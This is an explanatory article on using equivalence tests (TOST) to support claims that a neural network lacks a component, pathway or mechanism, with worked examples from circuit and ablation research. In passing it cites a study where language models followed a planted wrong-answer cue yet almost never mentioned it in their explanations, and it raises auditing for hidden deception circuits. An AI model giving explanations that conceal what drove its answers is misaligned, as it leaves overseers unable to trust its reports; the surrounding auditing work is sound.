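# Equivalence testing for claims that a model lacks a mechanism

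## What is being claimed when a model is said to lack a mechanism?

Equivalence testing is a statistical method for showing that an effect is too small to matter, whereas an ordinary significance test is used to show that an effect exists. The difference matters in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained neural networks, because researchers there often want to report that something is missing. An absence claim is a claim that a component, pathway or mechanism plays no meaningful part in a behaviour, or does not exist in the model at all. These claims range from modest ones, such as that one small part of a network plays no role in some behaviour, to very ambitious ones, such as that a model has no circuit for deceiving its users.

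### Transformers, circuits and the logit difference

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, with higher logits for tokens that are more likely to come next according to the model. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

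A model keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Both read from the stream and add their output back to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the stream at any layer is therefore the original input plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, so it makes sense to ask what a single head or MLP contributes. A component is any part of the network that researchers can intervene on: a head, a whole layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of the network's internal values (its activations). A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose carries out a particular behaviour.

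*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides a much-studied example in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The paper traces this ability to a circuit of 26 heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

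Their main score was the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, that difference makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this score partly because it can reveal components that make the right answer less likely. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), another advantage is that the score changes continuously, while accuracy changes only when the model's top answer does.

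### Ablation

Researchers use ablation to find out what a component does. They remove its contribution and measure what changes. Later layers still need some input, so removing the contribution always means replacing it with something else, and there are three common choices of replacement.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as if it were a constant, so zeroing it disrupts more than the behaviour under study. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues took this average over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but left no name as the obvious answer. Resample ablation uses the component's actual output on a different input, such as the same sentence with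 other names.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer resampling, since it tends to keep activations closer to values the network normally produces. It also lets researchers ask a narrower question. If they run the prompt "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and swap in activations from "Joe Biden is the leader of", the swap affects components that depend on which leader is named. It doesn't affect a component that only registers that the answer will be a country, because that is true of both prompts. Such a component would show no effect in this test but could still be essential to the answer.

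### Four absence claims

"The model has no mechanism for this" can mean at least four things, which differ in how much they rule out. In the table, the margin is the smallest effect that would matter, and the researcher fixes it in advance.

| Absence claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| This component has a negligible effect on this score. | Ablating the component, in the stated way and on the stated kind of input, moves the average score by at least the margin. |
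| This pathway does not carry this variable. | Changing only the variable's value along the pathway shifts the output to match, by more than an equally large change without that content. |
| The model cannot do X by any internal route. | One input on which the model does X, by whatever route. |
| No mechanism of kind K exists anywhere in the model. | One mechanism of kind K, even if it never affected an output that anyone looked at. |

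Claims about single components are common. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes an early case, in which Michel and colleagues (2019) zero-ablated the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed minimally to performance. That result covers heads taken singly. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could knock out any one MLP after the first layer and the model still did the Mary-and-John task well, but when they knocked out all of those MLPs together it could no longer do the task. (Some heads in the same model also act as backups and take over only after the researcher has removed the usual ones.)

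The claim that a pathway does not carry a variable can mean that the information is absent from the pathway or that the pathway's output does not depend on it, and anyone who makes the claim has to say which they mean. Eftekharizadeh (2026) draws this distinction in *What Would Falsify It?*, which gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In three models this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models almost never mentioned it when they then explained their answers, which raises the question of whether the computation behind the explanation used the cue. Reading the cue off the activations would refute the claim that the information is absent, but it would not refute the claim that the explanation does not use it. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a failed test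 supports only "not established", and only for the intervention, location, outcome and strength that the researcher tried.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) makes a carefully limited claim about a pathway. Ablating one attention head, Head 3, measurably changed what could be read out of the model. To test whether this effect travelled through four later heads, the researchers ablated Head 3 again while holding those four at their normal outputs. If the four heads had carried the whole effect, it would have vanished. On the 20% of inputs most dimmed by dust, it shrank by 3.0%, with a range of uncertainty from −0.6% to 6.4%. Holding four comparison heads fixed instead made the effect 4.1% larger, so holding heads fixed can itself shift the effect by about a few per cent in either direction. It is reasonable to conclude that the four heads carry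 little of the effect. The study lists the routes it did not exclude: many heads with small shares, the MLP layers, and a direct path from Head 3 to the readout.

A claim that the model cannot do X at all is much harder to support. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present. Failures are weak evidence of absence because they have many possible causes. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, gives the example of questions about the letters in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three multi-letter tokens, so a wrong answer may reflect how the text is split rather than an inability to reason about it. Barez and colleagues say that verifying the absence of a capability requires looking inside the model. That is fair, but looking inside is not enough alone, because an ablation needs a known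 target and "any internal route" includes routes that nobody has thought of.

The last claim, that no mechanism of kind K exists, would be easy to check with a complete inventory. Elhage and colleagues (2022) remark in *Toy Models of Superposition* that enumerating all of a model's features (roughly, the concepts that its activations represent) would make it easy to say that a given feature does not exist. Without a complete list, finding one structure is little evidence about whether others exist. For example, researchers have found a direction in activation space that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that other, unidentified structures for refusal may exist. The claim also requires a definition of K. Unless someone has said in advance what makes a circuit "deceptive", two people could look at the same circuit and disagree about whether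 it refutes the claim.

### The effect as an average

Researchers can test a broad claim that a model lacks a mechanism only by breaking it into narrower claims. A claim is narrow enough to test once it specifies a set of components, an intervention, a score and a distribution of inputs. One example is the claim that replacing a given attention head's output with its output on a random three-name sentence changes the logit difference by less than 0.1 on average, on sentences built from Wang and colleagues' templates.

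In symbols, let $S$ be the set of components, $g$ the score, $x$ an input drawn from the distribution $D$, and $r$ a replacement value drawn from the distribution $R$ (which may depend on $x$). The effect is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; r \sim R}\big[\, g(x;\, S \leftarrow r) - g(x) \,\big].$$

The expression in brackets is the score with the replacement in place minus the score without it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the inputs and replacements that the claim covers. Under zero ablation $r$ is always zero, under mean ablation it is a fixed average, and under resample ablation it varies from run to run. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) defines the importance of a component in nearly the same way, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) puts a wider range of interpretability results into this general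 form. The absence claim is that $\Delta$ lies within the margin on either side of zero.

Changing any of the four ingredients, starting with the components, can change the answer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits behind six tasks in several language models. When they built circuits out of heads and whole MLPs, with one of their two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. The difference was far larger when they built circuits out of individual neurons. The claim that a task has no circuit of its own would therefore look about right for heads and whole MLPs but wrong for neurons.

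The strength of the intervention matters too. Asiaee compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a version that kept half of the units in one layer. When about a tenth of the retained units were set to their values on another image, the two networks agreed 99% of the time. When half of them were, agreement fell to 69%.

The logit difference cancels anything that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally. A head that makes all names more likely could therefore have no effect on this score but a large effect on the probability of "Mary". A result also holds only for the distribution of prompts that the researcher sampled from, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that experiments of this type give no evidence about behaviour outside it.

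Even a perfectly measured $\Delta$ is only the result of an intervention. Concluding from it that "this component plays no part" requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three for experiments that replace activations: the chosen components cover all the causal pathways, the replacement does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and the score captures the property of interest. In a hand-picked sample of ten interpretability papers, they found none with a section setting out such assumptions.

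### Where the uncertainty comes from

As Asiaee notes, a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine a network's activations and output. A chatbot may pick its next word at random, but only after the network has computed the logits. If a claim covered exactly 400 sentences, with one stated replacement for each, a researcher could run them all and calculate the average effect exactly, without statistical inference.

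A claim that a model lacks a mechanism usually covers all sentences of a certain kind, but the researcher has run only a sample of them, often with replacement values that are also a sample. Another sample would have given a somewhat different average effect. The size of the difference depends on how much the effect varies from input to input, which can be a lot. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for the connections between components in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was often about half the size of the average.

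The standard error measures how far a sample average typically falls from the true one. For $n$ independently drawn inputs it is the standard deviation of the individual effects divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many inputs. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a researcher ablates a head on 400 sentences and the logit difference falls by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/20 = 0.04. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to each side of the average, which here gives a range from a fall of 0.13 to a rise of 0.03. The 95% describes the procedure: across many repetitions with fresh samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. (This assumes that the researcher chose the number of sentences beforehand. Someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good needs a wider, sequential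 interval.)

A significance test checks whether the data give grounds to reject a null hypothesis, usually that the true effect is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. In the invented example, the p-value is about 0.21, so if the head had no average effect, roughly one sample in five would still show a change of 0.05 or more in either direction. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

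When the null hypothesis is "no effect", a type I error is rejecting it when it is true, and so reporting an effect that does not exist. A type II error is failing to reject it when it is false, and so missing a real effect. Wrongly concluding that a component is uninvolved is therefore a type II error. The 0.05 threshold limits the rate of type I errors to 5%, but it sets no such limit on type II errors, whose rate depends on the size of the true effect, the spread across inputs and the number of inputs.

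## Why does a non-significant result not show that a component is uninvolved?

In the invented example above, ablating a head on 400 sentences lowered the logit difference by 0.05 on average, with a p-value of 0.21. This result does not show that the head plays no part in the task. A test of zero effect can come out non-significant because the true effect is zero or very small, or because the researcher collected too little data to detect an effect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that a non-significant p-value is consistent with both explanations.

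### Small effects and small samples

In large samples, a result is significant at the 0.05 level when the average effect is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so the same average effect can be significant in a large sample but not in a small one.

Suppose the researcher sees the same average fall of 0.05 and standard deviation of 0.8 in samples of three sizes. The last column below gives the chance of a non-significant result if the head's true effect is a fall of 0.1, the margin in the earlier example of a testable claim.

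| Sentences | Standard error | p-value for an observed fall of 0.05 | Chance of missing a true fall of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 400 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 29% |
| 1,600 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.1% |

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a positive result when a stated alternative is true. Here a positive result is "there is an effect" and the alternative is a fall of 0.1. The power is 24% with 100 sentences and 71% with 400. If non-significance counted as proof of absence, a researcher hoping to show absence would have an incentive to collect less data, because a smaller sample makes a non-significant result more likely.

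Very large samples cause the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures what language models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials and points out that, at that size, even an effect far too small to matter will produce an interval that excludes chance. So the result of a test against exactly zero depends heavily on sample size, and neither a significant nor a non-significant result shows whether the effect is large enough to matter. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, Patra and Jha (2026) therefore treat "the effect is negligible" as a separate claim that needs its own test, with "too small to matter" defined in advance.

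The mistake is easy to miss when a paper compares two results. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Lakens, 2016), a blog post aimed mainly at psychologists, describes researchers who report an effect in the experimental condition, where it was significant, and no effect in the control condition, where it was not. The same mistake can happen with attention heads. Suppose that ablating head A lowers the score by 0.09 and ablating head B lowers it by 0.07, each with a standard error of 0.04. The p-values are 0.02 and 0.08, so a researcher using a 0.05 threshold might conclude that A matters and B does not. But the two effects differ by only 0.02, and if the heads were tested on separate samples, the standard error of that difference is about 0.06.

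### Where the slogan came from

Medical researchers have often made this mistake, with serious consequences. In a short *BMJ* note, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when it had merely failed to find a significant difference. One of their examples was a trial of two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins, which enrolled 100 patients although a reported calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. With 100 patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by as much as the researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

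Another example comes from trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. According to Altman and Bland, the many non-significant trials led to a long delay before doctors appreciated the value of the main drug, streptokinase.

A conclusion isn't false just because the trial behind it was too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits claims that shrunken language models perform as well as the originals. It labels a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if the developers used fewer test questions than an equivalence test would need, but it doesn't call any claim wrong for that reason.

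"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", the title of Altman and Bland's note, is now a familiar slogan, but the phrase is a century older. Matthew Brewer traces it to an 1895 dispute about whether an ice sheet had carried foreign boulders into England. A critic had asked where to find the ridge of debris that such a glacier should have left at its front. The geologist Thomas Sheppard replied that a missing ridge would not prove that there had been no ice, and credited the phrase to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself used absence of evidence to reject a theory that the sea had once covered the land. He argued that the sea would have left traces in countless places, and hardly any had turned up.

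Bell's argument was reasonable, and the slogan is false if taken literally. Brewer credits the philosopher Elliott Sober with first fully explaining why, in 2009. Failing to find evidence for a hypothesis counts strongly against it if the evidence would very probably have turned up had the hypothesis been true. If the evidence would probably have been missed anyway, the failure still counts against the hypothesis, but so weakly that ignoring it usually does no harm.

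### How much a failed search is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone searches, that a model contains some mechanism. Let $s$ be the sensitivity of the search, meaning the probability of finding the mechanism if it is there. Assume for now that the search produces no false positives.

The search can come up empty in two ways. The mechanism may be absent, which has probability $1-p$, or it may be present but missed, which has probability $p(1-s)$. The probability that it is absent, given that the search found nothing, is the share of the total that comes from real absence:

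$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{1-p}{(1-p) + p(1-s)}.$$

If 20 of 100 models contain the mechanism ($p = 0.2$), a search with sensitivity 0.9 finds it in 18 and misses it in two. The search finds nothing in 82 models, of which 80 (97.6%) lack the mechanism. A search with sensitivity 0.3 finds the mechanism in only six models and misses it in 14. It finds nothing in 94 models, of which 80 (85.1%) lack the mechanism.

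A figure of 85% may sound reassuring, but 80% of the models lacked the mechanism to begin with, so the weak search added only about five percentage points. For someone who started at even odds, the same search would raise the probability of absence from 50% to just 59%. In general, an empty search multiplies the odds of absence by $1/(1-s)$, which is 10 for the strong search and about 1.4 for the weak one. Researchers who report only that they looked and found nothing have left out the number that determines how much their result is worth. (They can estimate it by running the same search on models in which someone has deliberately planted the mechanism.)

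If a search produces no false alarms, finding a mechanism once proves that it exists, however poor the search was. Failing to find it proves that it is absent only if the search's sensitivity is exactly 1, so a claim of absence depends on the quality of the whole search.

A significance test normally gives a false alarm in 5% of the cases in which the true effect is zero. A non-significant result is therefore $0.95/(1-\text{power})$ times as likely under zero effect as under the stated alternative. In the invented example this ratio is about 3.2 with 400 sentences and 1.25 with 100, so a non-significant result from the smaller experiment is only very weak evidence for zero effect over a fall of 0.1. In the trial of 100 patients, the power was about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. The ratio was therefore about 1, and the researchers' non-significant result was no evidence for or against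 the worthwhile difference.

### The first hypothesis tests for circuits

Researchers who say that a circuit accounts for a behaviour are also claiming that the rest of the model plays no meaningful part in it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned such claims into formal hypothesis tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They represented each circuit as a set of edges (connections between components) and ablated the other edges.

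They tested six circuits. A tool called Tracr, which compiles a simple program into the weights of a transformer, supplied two whose true structure is known: one reverses a short sequence, and the other computes what proportion of a sequence so far consists of the letter x. The remaining four were circuits that researchers had found in trained models:

- the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small;
- a "greater-than" circuit, also in GPT-2 small, which completes text such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year;
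- an induction circuit in a two-layer model, which continues patterns that have appeared before (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it predicts "ley");
- a docstring circuit in a four-layer model, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Shi and colleagues proposed three "idealized" tests. In each, the null hypothesis favours the circuit, and the circuit passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis.

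| Test | Null hypothesis | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. | Both Tracr circuits | Mary-and-John, greater-than, induction, docstring |
| Independence | The score that the model gets on an input without the circuit is statistically unrelated to its normal score on that input. | Both Tracr circuits, induction | Mary-and-John, greater-than, docstring |
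| Minimality | Removing any given edge changes the score more than removing a random, supposedly useless edge would, over 90% of the time. | Both Tracr circuits, induction, docstring (but see below) | Mary-and-John, greater-than |

If a circuit performs as well as the full model, each should outscore the other about half of the time. The null hypothesis of equivalence is therefore $|\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}| < \epsilon$, where $\theta$ is the probability that the circuit outscores the model on a random input. Shi and colleagues set the tolerance $\epsilon$ to 0.1. The discovered circuits fell far outside this range. The Mary-and-John circuit won on 24% of inputs, the docstring circuit on 10%, the greater-than circuit on 7% and the induction circuit on 3%.

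The Tracr circuits perform identically to their models by design, so neither ever wins. The researchers could not apply the test to these circuits and counted them as passes. By definition, an exact copy of a model has a win rate of 0%, which, read literally, violates the null hypothesis. The win rate also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scored slightly below the model on every input would fail, while one that won narrowly on half of the inputs and lost badly on the other half would pass.

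The independence test assumes that if a circuit fully accounts for a model's performance, the model's scores without the circuit should be unrelated to its normal scores. Shi and colleagues measured how strongly the two sets of scores were related, then shuffled one set many times to see how strong a relationship would arise by chance. The p-values were 0.669 for induction, 0.01 for both Mary-and-John and docstring, and below 0.001 for greater-than.

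Shi and colleagues' minimality test checks whether a circuit contains unnecessary edges. To find out what removing a useless edge looks like, they added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these did nothing useful, and measured the effect of removing edges from them. The induction circuit passed. In the main text, the docstring circuit also passes, but according to an appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits passed, and fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges stood out from the random ones. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges without making it a worse match for the model, and about 20% of the Mary-and-John circuit's edges with little effect.

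### Passing for lack of data

The trouble with these tests is that a circuit can pass them because the experiment was too small. Suppose that a researcher runs the equivalence test on 20 prompts and the circuit outscores the model on 14 of them. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from an even split if the true win rate is 0.6, at the edge of the tolerance:

$$P(X \ge 14) + P(X \le 6) \approx 0.256, \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(20,\, 0.6).$$

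The p-value is well above 0.05, so the test retains the null hypothesis and the circuit passes as "equivalent". But a 90% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 0.49 to 0.86, and most of it lies above the range of 0.4 to 0.6 that would have to contain the whole interval to support equivalence. Any number of wins from 4 to 16 would pass. With six prompts or fewer, the circuit would pass even if it lost on every one.

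A standard equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the win rate is outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6. The circuit passes only if the data reject that hypothesis. With 20 prompts it could not pass, because even a 10–10 split gives a 90% interval of about 0.30 to 0.70.

The published failures still hold, because in those cases the data rejected the null hypothesis. A win rate of 3% or 24% is good evidence that a circuit does not match its model in this sense. The passes are weaker evidence because, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, passing the equivalence and independence tests means retaining the null hypothesis. The induction circuit's p-value of 0.669 for independence came from a dataset of 40 text sequences. It could mean that the rest of the model no longer tracks normal performance, or that the dataset was too small to show that it does. Shi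 and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not study the type II error of either test, so they did not establish how often a bad circuit would pass.

The minimality test has a similar problem. Because it tests many edges, Shi and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of edges tested. This is a standard precaution against false alarms, which in this test means wrongly calling an edge unnecessary. The correction therefore makes it easier for a circuit to pass, and this effect grows with the number of edges.

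Shi and colleagues also proposed two "flexible" tests that do place the burden of proof on the circuit. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit matches the model's behaviour better than at most 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits per comparison, a candidate must beat at least 96 to pass. The Mary-and-John and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits 30% as large. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuit's edges came from outside the candidate circuit, and all but docstring passed when they came from anywhere in the model.

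These results are good evidence that the circuits are special, but not that the rest of the model is irrelevant. A circuit can beat nearly every random circuit and still fall well short of the full model, as the win rates above show.

### Later tests that reverse the burden of proof

Later work by Asiaee fixes this problem by certifying a claim such as "fidelity is at least 0.9" only when the lower end of a confidence interval clears that threshold. Fidelity here is one minus the circuit's average disagreement with the full model, on a scale from 0 to 1. If there is too little data, the claim is not certified. The simplest interval extends 0.30 to either side of the average after 20 runs and needs 185 runs to reduce that margin to 0.10. A more elaborate one adapts to the variation in the data and cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in experiments that included the Mary-and-John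 circuit. Asiaee also provides sequential intervals for researchers who check results as they come in.

*ApproxBrain* (2026) applies the same principle to circuits in models based on connectomes, which are wiring diagrams of nervous systems. It certifies a circuit only if an upper confidence bound on the average loss of performance is within a tolerance, using test data not used to choose the circuit. (A second bound limits how often the circuit fails.) For a published walking circuit, the average loss over 32 runs was 0.0168, against a tolerance of 0.05. The bound on the average loss comes from resampling the observed runs, and the verdict depends on that choice. A bound that assumes nothing about the distribution of losses would be 0.216 above the average, far outside the tolerance. The more cautious bound seems reasonable with so few runs, since the worst run had a loss of 0.332.

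Researchers can sometimes avoid sampling altogether. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses mathematical verification to prove that the gap between a circuit's logits and the full model's stays below a tolerance for every input in a continuous region around a given input. Circuits found this way always stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. Circuits that had passed a check on sampled inputs stayed within it much less often, although they were about as large. The proofs take longer to compute and cover only that region.

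*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares its approach with that of Shi and colleagues, but it tests whether an effect is larger than its procedure for selecting components would produce by chance. Rejecting that null hypothesis is evidence that the selected components do something, but the paper states that it does not show that the set is minimal or unique.

Research on model behaviour and circuits has begun to use standard equivalence tests too. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them when comparing model architectures. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) uses them to check for confounds in a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. One of these confounds was position. For the model Qwen3-4B, its effect in free-form answers was 0.7 percentage points, and with 196 items the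 test showed that the effect was within 4.5 points of zero. The paper calls this a "confirmed null". On multiple-choice questions, which had fewer items, the test could not show that the effect was within even 15.2 points of zero, and the paper calls that result "unresolved".

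## How do two one-sided tests show that an effect is negligible?

The standard equivalence test, TOST (short for "two one-sided tests"), consists of an ordinary one-sided test against each end of the margin. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the margin.

### From generic drugs to psychology

TOST comes from research on generic drugs. A company that wants to sell a copy of an existing drug has to show that the copy delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original. A non-significant difference between the two is not enough to show this, as with the clinical trials discussed earlier.

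In the 1980s, many drug researchers tried to solve this problem by also checking the test's power. They declared two drugs equivalent if the difference was not significant and the trial had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin. Researchers could easily apply the same rule to an ablation, but Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, showed that this "power approach" can give absurd results.

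One of Schuirmann's examples has a margin of 20 units and a trial of about 12 people. Suppose the two drugs differ by 10 units on average. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the drugs pass. If the standard error is 2, the estimate is three times as precise, but the difference is significant, so the drugs fail. TOST reverses both verdicts, because the true difference could plausibly be more than 20 when the standard error is 6 but almost certainly isn't when it is 2.

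The power approach also has no fixed error rate. When the true difference is exactly as large as the margin, its chance of wrongly declaring equivalence can reach 6.0% in a trial of that size and 9.6% in a larger one, and the maximum approaches 20% as trials grow. Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, recommended TOST instead. The agency now accepts two drugs as equivalent if a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their averages lies between 80% and 125%. (These limits look lopsided, but 1.25 is 1/0.8, so they are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.)

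Psychologists mostly ignored equivalence testing, despite several earlier introductions to it, until the 2010s, when many well-known findings failed to replicate and researchers needed a way to report that an effect had not reappeared. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gave them the formulas, a spreadsheet and free software. The article also reports that 108 papers in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", and that almost all of them based this on a non-significant result. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018), in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*, provided a tutorial that also covers ways to choose the margin.

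Lakens's main example is a study in which people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgments. The original study had 21 people in each group. A replication with 95 and 89 people in its two groups found average judgments of 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale, and used a margin of 0.384 points. Both one-sided tests rejected differences that large, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.004. The replication therefore supports the conclusion that any difference is probably smaller than 0.384 points, which is stronger than saying that it did not find the effect.

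### The two tests

Let $\Delta$ be the true average effect of an ablation and $m$ the margin. The claim that the effect is negligible, $-m < \Delta < m$, can be false in two ways, and each has its own null hypothesis:

$$H_{01}: \Delta \le -m \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_{02}: \Delta \ge m.$$

Under the first hypothesis, the ablation lowers the score by at least the margin. Under the second, it raises the score by at least the margin. If $\bar{d}$ is the average change in the sample and $\mathrm{SE}$ is its standard error, the two test statistics are

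$$t_L = \frac{\bar{d} + m}{\mathrm{SE}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar{d} - m}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The statistics $t_L$ and $t_U$ measure how many standard errors the sample average lies above the lower and upper ends of the margin, respectively. An ordinary test of zero effect uses $\bar{d}/\mathrm{SE}$, which is the same formula without the margin. The researcher rejects the first hypothesis if $t_L$ is at least a critical value $c$, and the second if $t_U$ is at most $-c$. For one-sided tests at the 5% level, $c$ is about 1.645 in large samples and slightly more in small ones.

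The effect counts as negligible only if both tests reject their null hypotheses. Researchers usually report the larger of the two p-values, because if that one is below 0.05, so is the other.

TOST doesn't need a correction for running two tests. Researchers often make each test stricter when one success out of several would be enough to make a claim, because each extra test then raises the risk of a false positive. In TOST, both tests have to succeed. If the true effect is a rise of at least $m$, the second null hypothesis is true, and the researcher can declare the effect negligible only by wrongly rejecting it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to reject the first hypothesis as well can't make this mistake more likely. The same argument works for a fall of at least $m$, and since the true effect can't be both, the overall risk of wrongly declaring it negligible is at most 5%.

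Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and the same reasoning covers claims about several components. Suppose a researcher wants to claim that each of ten heads, ablated one at a time, has a negligible effect. If all ten have to pass, the researcher can test each at the 5% level. But if the researcher tests 144 heads and lists whichever ones pass, the tests need a correction because the list could contain several mistakes.

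### Why the interval is 90%

There is a simpler way to carry out TOST. Rearranging the two conditions for rejection gives

$$\bar{d} - c\,\mathrm{SE} \ge -m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar{d} + c\,\mathrm{SE} \le m.$$

The expressions on the left are the two ends of a confidence interval around the sample average. This is a 90% interval because $c$ leaves 5% in each tail. Both tests reject exactly when the whole interval lies inside the margin.

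The chance of wrongly declaring an effect negligible is at most 5%, even though the interval is 90% rather than the usual 95%. If the true effect is a large rise, this mistake can happen only when the whole interval falls below it, which occurs 5% of the time. The whole interval lies above the true effect another 5% of the time, but then the effect is not declared negligible.

A 95% interval can also be built so that it always agrees with TOST. One method is to take the 90% interval and extend it to zero if it doesn't already include zero. The result contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, because an interval that includes zero can miss the true effect only by ending somewhere between the two. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) covers such intervals in detail.

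### One ablation at three sample sizes

Suppose a researcher replaces an attention head's output with its output on another prompt and measures the change in the logit difference. The margin is 0.15 logits. The logit difference rises by 0.04 on average, and the change has a standard deviation of 0.9 across prompts. The table shows what these figures would mean with three different numbers of prompts.

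| Prompts | Standard error | 90% interval | p-value against zero | TOST p-value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.090 | −0.109 to 0.189 | 0.66 | 0.11 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 0.045 | −0.034 to 0.114 | 0.37 | 0.007 | Negligible |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.025 to 0.055 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | Different from zero, but negligible |

With 100 prompts, the statistics are $t_L = 0.19/0.09 = 2.11$ and $t_U = -0.11/0.09 = -1.22$. The first test rejects a fall of 0.15 or more, but the second doesn't reject a rise of 0.15 or more. The head may well have a negligible effect, but the data don't establish it. With this standard error, the interval extends 0.149 to each side of the average, so both tests would have rejected only if the average had been within 0.001 of zero.

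With 400 prompts, $t_U$ is −2.44 and both tests reject. The result of an ordinary significance test is non-significant with both 100 and 400 prompts, so it doesn't distinguish the two situations.

With 10,000 prompts, the effect is clearly different from zero, but the whole interval lies far inside the margin. The head changes the score by an amount that the researcher decided beforehand was too small to matter. A researcher who looked only at the ordinary test would report that the head is involved.

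### Four possible verdicts

Combining TOST with an ordinary test against zero gives four possible verdicts. The example above produced three of them.

| | Not significantly different from zero | Significantly different from zero |
|---|---|---|
| **90% interval inside the margin** | Negligible, and possibly zero (400 prompts) | Not zero, but negligible (10,000 prompts) |
| **90% interval not inside the margin** | Inconclusive (100 prompts) | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to matter |

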